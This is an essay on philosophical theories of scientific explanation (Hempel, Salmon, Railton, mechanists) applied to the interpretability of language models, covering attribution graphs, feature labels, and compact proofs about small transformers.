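Salmon's own proposal, the statistical-relevance model, gives up the idea that an explanation is an argument. Suppose a language model is asked for the capital of Texas and says "Houston". We begin with how often it says "Houston" when people ask about state capitals, perhaps once in 10,000 answers. Then we divide those questions by everything that changes the probability of "Houston", such as the state and the wording, until no further division makes a difference. The explanation consists of the initial probability, the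 probability in each group, and the group that our question belongs to, where the probability is, say, 0.02. If the model had said "Austin", the same division into groups would have explained that. Salmon accepted this and admitted that many people would find it counterintuitive.

For language models, however, we can divide the group further. Sampling software normally gets its "random" numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. In a common method, the software assigns each token an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the token's probability. "Austin" might have the interval from 0 to 0.97 and "Houston" the one from 0.97 to 0.99. If the formula produces 0.981, the software picks "Houston". Someone who knows the seed can therefore deduce the token, which gives us a D-N explanation again. The seed is a further fact that undermines the statistical explanation, as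 Jones's weak heart was in the penicillin example.

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, reserves probabilistic explanation for events that really happen by chance, such as the decay of a uranium atom. The best possible explanation there derives the probability of decay from physics and adds that, by chance, the atom decayed. There is no reason why it decayed when it did. There is a reason why the model produced the word "Houston", though it is uninteresting and most users will never know it. When we cite the probability of 0.02, we are summarising a deterministic process.

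Erasmus and colleagues use the I-S model differently, to explain why a network is accurate, with details of its training serving as statistical laws. Páez objects that Hempel meant the model for individual events, and that it's unclear how details of training could be laws. This seems right, and Erasmus and colleagues never state such a law. Páez also says that a trained network's weights can't figure in an I-S explanation, because the network doesn't behave randomly. The network does compute its probabilities without randomness, but when software samples a token from them, the I-S explanation cites a probability that depends on the weights.

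### The same prompt and a different answer

A model that always picks the most probable token often still gives different answers to the same prompt, so sampling is not the only source of variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

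The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can matter. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds that to 100, it rounds to 101. Servers process prompts from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the texts then diverge. He and colleagues rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

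"For every input x, this model outputs f(x)" is not quite true of a model on a busy server. The process is still deterministic, and we can repair the D-N argument by adding premises about the order of the additions. But then a complete explanation of why two users got different answers to the same input may have to include how many other people were using the service at the time.

### Railton's ideal text

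For Railton, a complete explanation of an event is an "ideal explanatory text" that covers every link in the network of causes that led to it. At every level from particles upwards, the text includes the laws behind each link, a derivation of those laws from deeper theory, and a description of the mechanisms. If time has no beginning, the text is infinite.

Nobody will ever write out a whole ideal text, and Railton doesn't think anyone should try. Scientists want to be able to produce any part of it when they need to. An ordinary explanation is good to the extent that it gives correct information about the ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" mentions no law, but anyone who hears it learns one of the central facts in the text. Explanation is therefore a matter of degree. Railton admits that even the statement that the ideal text is more than a hundred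 words long would technically count, though it would explain the least.

The complete computation supplies the part of the ideal text that runs from the prompt to the probabilities, in enormous detail. It leaves out how the weights got their values. Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that the question of why someone got a certain prediction can cover the whole history behind it, including the data and the training. The computation also leaves out the hardware. Páez mentions an argument that the same program uses different physical parts of the computer each time it runs, so the hardware part of the ideal text would differ between runs even when the calculation was the same.

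The computation also contains too much. The ideal text describes the causes of the output, and h₃ isn't one of them, so its activity doesn't belong in the text. Salmon uses Railton's idea to separate relevance from salience. Whether a part of the network is relevant to an output is an objective fact, and it determines what belongs in the text. Salience, or which of the relevant parts are worth mentioning, depends on who is asking.

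The most important omission, at least for interpretability, is what stays the same from case to case. Railton discusses a gas in a container, under the old assumption that molecules obey deterministic laws. We could explain the state of the gas in complete detail by tracing every molecule from its starting position to where it is now, but we might never notice that almost any other starting arrangement would also have ended up near equilibrium. Railton counts that last fact as information about the ideal text, because it describes the kind of causal process at work.

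A similar fact about N is that it outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. This fact does not appear in the derivation for the inputs 1 and 1, but we can find it by working through the other three cases. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to work through.

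## Is a feature-level account elliptical, partial or only a sketch?

The sentence about the "Texas" and "say a capital" features leaves out most of the computation, but that doesn't automatically make it a bad explanation. A printout of the whole computation would contain far too much. A section of Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* covers which omissions matter.

### Harmless and serious omissions

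Hempel calls the explanation of the melted butter elliptical. Any listener could add the missing premises to make a complete D-N argument. Another example is explaining the small rainbow in a lawn sprinkler's spray by saying that the droplets reflect and refract sunlight.

Adding what the listener already knows completes the butter explanation, but it doesn't close the more serious gap in Freud's explanation of a slip of the pen. One September, Freud was eager to work but had few patients, and one of them had written that she would come on 20 October. He later noticed that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes, under the correct date in September. He explained that he had been wishing she were already there. He mentions no law, so Hempel supplies one: if a person with a strong wish makes a slip, the slip will take a form that expresses the wish. Even if we grant this law, and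 grant that Freud was about to make a slip, it follows only that he would make *some* slip that expressed the wish. He might have written her name next to an empty appointment instead. Hempel calls the explanation partial because its premises establish only that the slip would belong to a wide class, of which the actual slip is one member.

A partial explanation gets weaker as the class it places the phenomenon in gets wider, and an example in one of Hempel's footnotes shows how weak it can be. Suppose we can fully explain why an iron bar is hot but have no idea why it is magnetic. Our explanation implies that the bar is hot or magnetic. Magnetic things are a subclass of things that are hot or magnetic, so we formally have a partial explanation of the magnetism, but it is obviously worthless. Calling an explanation partial is therefore little praise unless the class is narrow enough to be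 interesting.

Hempel also rejects two common complaints that explanations are incomplete. The first is that nobody can explain every aspect of an event such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. That's true, but only because an event has endless aspects, including the temperature of the lava at every point and the display of certain victims' remains in a Naples museum. We can explain only what a sentence states, for example that the eruption lasted a certain number of hours. The second complaint is that an explanation leaves its own premises unexplained. Every explanation does, because explaining them would take further premises, which would need explaining too, and so on for ever.

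Some accounts are too vague to count as elliptical or partial. Hempel calls them explanation sketches. They give an outline that further research might turn into a proper argument, with premises definite enough to test.

No strict test separates elliptical explanations, partial explanations and sketches. The classification depends on what the speaker meant and what the audience already knows. Hempel mentions a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. This explanation is elliptical for a listener who knows how thermostats work. A listener who doesn't might be just as satisfied but unable to fill in the rest. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is complete, including when the explanation uses familiar feature labels such as "Texas".

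### How to make an attribution graph

The Austin sentence follows a long series of simplifications. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph.

In a transformer, attention alternates with blocks of neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each token. The researchers first train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. It uses only a few features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its imitation was far from perfect, with a normalised reconstruction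 error of 21.7%.

Next they replace the MLPs with the transcoder, which gives the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most probable token matched the original's on about half of these prompts. On the other half, even a flawless derivation from the replacement model would lead to a false conclusion about the original's most probable token.

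To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. If the real MLP outputs 10 at some point and the transcoder predicts 8, they add an "error node" that contributes the missing 2. They also freeze the attention patterns (the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others) and the factors that rescale the activations at the values they had in the original. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly. If the transcoder had predicted 3, the error node would have contributed 7, and the outputs would still match. Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly that the match doesn't show that the two networks work in the same way.

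Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. On this one prompt, the influence of a feature s on a later feature t is

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

and t becomes active if its incoming influences add up to more than a threshold. The attribution graph has a node for each token, active feature, error and likely output, and an arrow for each influence.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. They can typically remove nine nodes in ten and lose only about 20% of the behaviour explained. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors and pruned nodes. For one prompt that called for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The researchers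 then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and draw a diagram with a few boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and say that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including the one about Dallas, come from that quarter.

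### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model might work out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues' graph contains both kinds of route. The "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and together these activate "say Austin" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features also raise the score of "Austin" directly. Another positive connection runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

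A graph describes the corrected replacement model, so the researchers intervened on the original model. Having already labelled and grouped the features, they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but largely spared "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

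In the best-known experiment, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one state's features for another's. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" features in the middle and "say Sacramento" at the end. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some features for places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly before the answer changed.

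These are good results, and it's hard to see why the swap would work if the "Texas" features played no part in the original answer. But the experiments test the graph only roughly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that they usually change several features at once, check only whether the effects go in the right direction, and choose the layers where the effect is largest. When they compared the corrected replacement model with the original more systematically, a disturbance had similar effects in both models after one layer, but the effects diverged as it passed through more layers.

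Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since reported the same intermediate step in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model. It also activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features, and it also has a shortcut. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) made software for producing attribution graphs freely available.

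In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder, and found 257 that contributed strongly. They picked out 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they turned down "Texas", for instance, the model named the capital of another state. By varying a single "say a capital" neuron, they could also get the model to answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

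### What the Austin sentence leaves out

The Austin sentence needs at least two further premises, one stating how strongly the two groups of features push towards "Austin" and another stating that nothing else pushes harder the other way. Unlike the fact that butter melts, these premises are not common knowledge. A newspaper reader can't supply them, and before 2025 the researchers couldn't have either. But a researcher with the graph open can look up the strengths and add up everything else. For that researcher, the sentence abbreviates a much longer argument, so it is elliptical.

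This also covers most of what pruning removes. Lindsey and colleagues call a large share of the active features on any prompt "boring". In an arithmetic problem, for example, many features indicate only that the text is about numbers. The model's computation depends on these features, but a colleague would guess that they are there.

The error nodes' values are known exactly, so the addition works out, and Hempel never required every premise to have an interpretable label. But nobody knows what those values represent, and the only way to find them for a new prompt is to run the original network, which already produces the answer. The argument with error nodes is therefore valid but can't predict the output in advance, which is awkward for an account that is supposed to satisfy Hempel. If we drop the error nodes and argue from features alone, the argument might no longer lead to "Austin".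 The 50% figure for the uncorrected replacement shows that this risk is real.

When errors dominate, a feature-level account has no fuller explanation to abbreviate. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. They wanted to know how it had recognised the request, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see the features connected with refusal but not where those features came from, so an account of this refusal is a sketch at best.

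The graph includes which tokens the model attended to, but doesn't explain why it attended to them. By Hempel's standard this doesn't make the explanation incomplete, since every explanation has premises that it doesn't explain. This seems acceptable in the Dallas case, but in other cases the unexplained premise is exactly what people wanted to know. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, of which (B) was 1945. The graph traces the model's "B" to features on the tokens that follow the letter B in the question. This graph, of a kind they call "essentially useless", explains how the letter got from the question to the answer, but not how the model knew that 1945 was right.

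It would be better to say that the graph answers a different question. If we take "the model attended to option B and not to A or C" as the new explanandum, the researchers have some clues and a conjecture, so their explanation is a sketch. They found three features that seem to be active on the correct option, and their interventions showed that these features matter. In 2025 they could still only guess how the model uses them to direct attention. By 2026 the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offered a tool from OpenMOSS that adds attention to circuit tracing. So people are filling in this part of the sketch, as Hempel hoped they would with sketches in general.

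A feature's label can also be wrong, which is worse than an omission because Hempel requires an explanation's premises to be true. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe what it takes to show that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature should be active when the text mentions the bridge in any wording or language, reach its highest values only then, and change the output accordingly when turned up. One model with this feature turned up answered a question about the most fattening food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". Beckmann and Queloz also warn that sparse autoencoders may produce features that don't correspond to the network's own.

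It's easy to mislabel features even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues at first interpreted one feature in an addition problem as "the sum ends in 5", when it was really "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". In the Dallas graph, one of the "Texas" features is active mainly in texts about law and government in Texas. This narrower meaning makes little difference to the answer "Austin", but it would matter to someone using the label to predict what the feature does in a question about Texan cooking.

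Arora's neurons avoid reconstruction error because they are parts of the network itself. The researchers left out everything outside the 23 neurons, but they could put it back. That makes the account considerably more elliptical and less of a sketch. But the labels are messier. One of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons is primarily about Houston. Arora and colleagues also freeze attention, so it remains as unexplained as before.

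### This token, its probability, or this token rather than another

So far the explanandum has been that "Austin" got the highest probability. Hempel's point about Vesuvius also applies to "the model's answer". It is an event with endless aspects, so we have to choose which sentence about it to explain before we can judge whether an explanation is complete.

A small example helps. A network first gives every token a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

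probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that the features contribute as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Austin | Sacramento | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" features | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "Say a capital" features | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total score | 6 | 3 | 3 |

"Austin" comes first with a probability of about 91%. If we have overlooked a feature that lowers its score by 1, "Austin" still comes first, but its probability is about 79%. If the feature lowers the score by 4, "Austin" comes last.

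To explain why "Austin" ranked highest, all we need to know about the rest of the network is that it doesn't close a gap of 3 points. That is a fairly modest premise when the gap is large, and a researcher with the graph can check it for the given prompt. The feature-level account of this ranking therefore still counts as elliptical, with the reservation about errors.

The Austin sentence doesn't explain the exact probability. The same two features are compatible with 91%, 79% and many other values, so the sentence establishes at best that the probability was high. Like Freud's wish, it accounts for a wide class of outcomes but not for the particular one we asked about. Hempel makes a similar distinction between explaining why a heated copper rod got longer and explaining by how much. The overlooked feature is also plausible. In the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues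 found a feature that makes "Austin" less likely exactly when it is the likely next token. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure. Explaining why the probability was 91% and not 99% would involve parts of the network that the Austin sentence ignores and that the researchers don't yet understand.

The third kind of question is why the model preferred "Austin" to a particular alternative. In the table, "Austin" beats "Sacramento" by 3 points, all from the "Texas" features, because the "say a capital" features help both answers equally. Against "Houston", the "Texas" features cancel out and the "say a capital" features make the difference. A complete answer to "why Austin rather than Sacramento?" can therefore omit "say a capital" and be shorter than a complete answer to "why Austin?". The experiments fit this pattern. Inhibiting "Dallas" made the model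 name other capitals, and inhibiting "say a capital" made it name something that wasn't a capital.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that attribution graphs explain why a model did one thing on a prompt but not why it didn't do another. One reason is that the graphs contain only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, it answers because these features are inactive, but that also means they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", where the "can't answer" features stayed on.

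What a set of neurons explains also depends on the output from which the tracing starts. In their experiments on subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues trace the difference between two scores, such as those of "is" and "are". This addresses why the model favors "is" rather than "are", and about 200 neurons were enough for an almost perfect result. For the capitals, they trace the *sum* of the scores of the five most probable tokens. If "Austin" and "Sacramento" were both among the five, a neuron that raised "Austin" by 2 and lowered "Sacramento" by 2 would leave that sum unchanged, although it would be a large part of the answer to "why Austin rather than Sacramento?". They did find "Texas" neurons, and steering showed that these matter. Strictly, though, the 257 neurons explain why the top five tokens together scored so high.

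Sometimes an account is partial even for the most obvious question. GPT-2 can continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible number, and Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to this task. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues' summary, some features suppress numbers below 11 and promote larger ones, while others promote large numbers whatever the first year was. These features explain why the model chose a number above 11, but not why it chose that particular number. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which makes no sense for the task. That feature might help explain why the model picked one number over the next, but nobody would have thought to supply it as a tacit premise.

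### Mechanism sketches and the value of detail

Philosophers who study mechanisms also speak of sketches. They consider an explanation incomplete when it leaves out parts of the mechanism, what the parts do, or how they fit together, whereas Hempel considered it incomplete when it lacked laws or facts from which the outcome would follow. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver distinguished a mechanism *sketch*, which has gaps that nobody can fill yet, from a mechanism *schema*, an abstract description that scientists can fill in with parts they already know. Schemas correspond roughly to Hempel's elliptical explanations.

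Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver applied the idea to psychology in 2011. Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler tasks, without describing how the brain carries them out. Piccinini and Craver argued that these functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, and not a separate kind of explanation independent of neuroscience, as some philosophers had thought. The analyses leave out the structures that perform the tasks. Adding these structures produces an ordinary mechanistic explanation.

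"The model finds the state and then finds its capital" is a functional analysis in this sense, and someone could have proposed it without looking inside the network. The Dallas graph adds the parts that carry out the two steps. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook name three activities that this kind of research borrows from the life sciences. Decomposition splits an ability into tasks, localisation assigns the tasks to parts, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what the researchers have learned. Circuit tracing does a great deal of decomposition and localisation. Its closest equivalent to recomposition is the replacement model, which agreed with the original network about half the time.

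Craver has also warned about filler words such as "encode", "activate" and "represent", which can name a job without describing how anything does it. In an attribution graph, "activate" is more than filler because every arrow has a numerical weight, but "represent" is backed only by a label such as "Texas".

An account can meet one standard but not the other. The toy network N outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1, so it outputs 0 when both are. This argument meets Hempel's conditions without mentioning the hidden units. A mechanist would call it a description of what N does, and would want to know about h₁ and h₂. The Dallas graph, by contrast, gives a mechanist quite a lot but gives very little to someone who wants a rule that also covers the next prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did on a single run. The graphs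 can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but they don't directly show how it adds two numbers in general.

Kästner and Crook think people need this sort of general knowledge for safety, and they give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Pointing out that the label influenced the result doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels. Their account left out nearly all of CLIP's computation, but it was more useful than a complete trace of how CLIP classified one apple.

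Adding detail to an explanation doesn't always make it better, even when the explanation has gaps. Critics have accused the mechanists of believing that it does. In 2014 Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that some computations recur in many parts of the brain with different biological machinery, and that we can explain why they are so common without describing that machinery. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in the same year that very simplified models can explain a pattern shared by many systems by showing why the differences between the systems don't matter. Craver and David Kaplan replied that mechanists want only relevant details, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained.

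The reply works well for "why Austin rather than Sacramento?", where the "say a capital" features are real and active but irrelevant. It also deals with h₃, the idle unit in N, and it means that a graph with 55 nodes isn't automatically worse than one with 236. If the other 181 nodes make no difference to the contrast, a graph without them is complete for that question, whatever its completeness score.

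The critics have a better case when the question is about several models at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B all seem to use Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. Describing the 30 million features for one of them in more detail wouldn't explain why the others do it too. Beckmann and Queloz suggest a more promising kind of answer in their account of how features arise. A network learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if the distinction helps it predict the next word, and otherwise doesn't. Perhaps representing which state a city is in helps with so many sentences that any decent language model will learn to do it. This is only a sketch, and it mentions no features or neurons of any particular model. The agreement between the three models may be somewhat less impressive than it looks, since Arora and colleagues had read the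 earlier study when they picked their 23 neurons out of 257.

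## Can a mechanistic account be turned into a proof of what a network does?

If an explanation is elliptical, somebody should be able to fill in the missing premises and derive the outcome. Nobody can yet do this for the Dallas prompt without relying on error nodes, but researchers have made more progress with much smaller networks trained on exact mathematical tasks.

### The largest of four numbers

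Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to find the largest of k numbers. In the main experiments, k is 4 and the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, for a total of about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of all possible lists.

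The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. A network pays more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 52 gets about 40 times as much attention as 49. The network then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing information about order from the attention scores left the accuracy essentially unchanged.

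The last section discussed accounts such as "It attends to the largest number and copies it." Such an account doesn't prove that the network gives the right answer, because the attention to smaller numbers isn't zero and the copying isn't perfect. Gross and colleagues therefore write a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. They prove once, on paper, that the bound holds for any network of this design, then run the program on the actual weights. If it returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of lists. Most of the proof is the record of this calculation, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

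A wrong interpretation can make the guarantee weak but can't make it false. The program calculates from the weights how far the network attends to larger numbers and copies them, and it assumes the worst case for everything else.

### Counting the cases

The simplest such program finds the network's exact accuracy by running it on every list. There are 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216 lists, and the calculation takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. But someone could write this proof without knowing anything about the network, and would learn only its accuracy from it.

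A shorter proof has to exploit some structure. In the earlier list 17, 52, 8, 30, the 17 and the 8 are distractors. The last number matters separately because the network computes its answer at the last position. Instead of this list, the program checks simpler lists with only one kind of distractor, such as 17, 52, 17, 30 and 8, 52, 8, 30. Attention takes a weighted average, so, roughly, a mixture of distractors can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network gets all the simpler lists right, it gets the mixed list right too.

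That leaves the largest number, the last number and the distractor to vary. If the largest number is m, the last number has m + 1 possible values, 0 to m, and the distractor can be any of the m smaller numbers. Adding up m(m + 1) for every m from 0 to 63 gives 87,360 combinations, each with a few variants depending on how often the distractor occurs.

We can shorten the proof again by grouping all the distractors that are far enough below the largest number and assuming the worst about them, instead of checking them one by one. Now only the largest and the last number vary, which makes 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 pairs, again with a few variants each.

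| Proof | Cases | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 16,777,216 | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| One distractor at a time | 87,360 | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Distractors lumped together | 2,080 | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter ones generally gave weaker guarantees. Some of the shortest guaranteed less than 30%, and a few almost nothing.

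For lists of four numbers, running the network on every list is feasible. For lists of 20, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the number used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proof that considers one distractor at a time takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average of 88.4%. So proving something about longer lists requires some understanding of the network.

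These proofs are derivations in Hempel's sense, with the weights as particular facts. The second proof also explains individual answers. If it covers the list 17, 52, 8, 30, we can derive that the network answers 52 without running it on that list. But for several per cent of lists, the networks answer correctly and the proof doesn't establish this, so the filled-in explanation doesn't explain those answers.

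### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). Each matrix has a main pattern, which the researchers understand, and a remainder that looks like random noise. The product of the four remainders changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is harmless.

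However, a short proof is supposed to avoid long calculations like multiplying out the matrices. If we know only the size of each remainder, we have to assume that they could combine in the worst way. One method of measuring their size gives a limit of 43, which means the network might attend more to a number six too low. A method that takes less computation gives 2,732, which is useless. With some ingenuity, Gross and colleagues lowered the limit to 5.67, which is still about three times the true value.

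A simpler case, the sum of 100 errors that are each +1 or −1, shows why this happens. If the signs are random, the total will usually be between −20 and 20. But someone who knows only that each error has size 1 can't rule out a total of 100. In a deep network, the same problem recurs at every layer.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors fail to accumulate. This would be a problem for the idea that mechanistic explanations are elliptical. The most important premise these explanations leave unstated is usually that the rest of the network doesn't matter much. Even if that premise is true, it may have no proof much shorter than the full computation, in which case nobody can simply fill it in.

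### Addition on a clock

The best-known success in reverse-engineering a network concerns modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised these and only much later learned to do the others.

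The network turns addition into rotation:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

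With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, while the correct answer would score 1. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer may score almost as high as the right one at one frequency, but it scores lower at the others.

The evidence for this account is very good. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before. But these measurements show that the right sines and cosines come out of the MLP without showing how 512 ReLU neurons produce them.

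Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled in this step for a closely related kind of network, on a clock with 59 hours. These networks use a variant known as the "pizza" algorithm. They average the points for a and b on the circle, which gives a point in the direction of half the sum, and the MLP then has to double the angle. Each neuron responds most to one direction φ, and its effect on the scores is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' contributions therefore add up to approximately this integral:

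∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − kc)

Here φ runs once around the circle, s is half the angle of a + b, and k now includes the factor 2π/59. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

An estimate made of rectangles is always somewhat off. Yip and colleagues checked every input and found that the actual error was between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved an upper bound on the error from the weights alone, in a number of steps that grows with the number of neurons, not the number of inputs. This bound was between 48% and 70%. It is much higher than the actual error because the proof adds up the largest possible error of every rectangle, while in reality some rectangles are too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel out. The researchers write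 that they don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

The pizza algorithm works poorly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and gives little information about the sum. Its formula also fitted the networks' scores less well than the formula for Nanda's original algorithm. Yip and colleagues traced the poorer fit to a weak second frequency in each neuron, which earlier researchers had missed. This frequency is twice the main one and compensates when a and b are on opposite sides.

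### Two accounts of the same networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare explanations. Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and learn to output the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

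Two groups had already proposed explanations of how such networks work. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the networks rely on certain sets of rearrangements called cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the two mechanisms inconsistent and use the case to argue that the field needs better criteria for choosing between explanations. They regard compact proofs as a promising criterion.

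Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either of the older accounts. They then found a structure that both groups had overlooked, a small set of vectors inside the network that the matrices only rearrange. Using it, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, three times faster than by running every pair through the network. Many of the networks without a good guarantee also did not fit the new account.

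The two older accounts seem to have been incomplete rather than simply false. The matrices are in the network, and Wu and colleagues see their own account as a step towards unifying the other two. But until they attempted a proof, nobody could tell how much the older accounts left out.

### Estimates instead of proofs

A proof has to allow for all the errors pointing the same way, even if this is extremely unlikely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also funded Gross and colleagues' work, is looking for an alternative to proof. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed presuming that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1, and A and B each have a 50% chance of being 1. Presuming independence, we estimate a 25% chance that the circuit outputs 1. If we then learn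 that B is a copy of A, we raise the estimate to 50%. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets a target for such estimates. People normally estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that an algorithm could use to estimate the average at least as well as sampling does in the same time. ARC accepts that such an explanation might be as incomprehensible to humans as the network.

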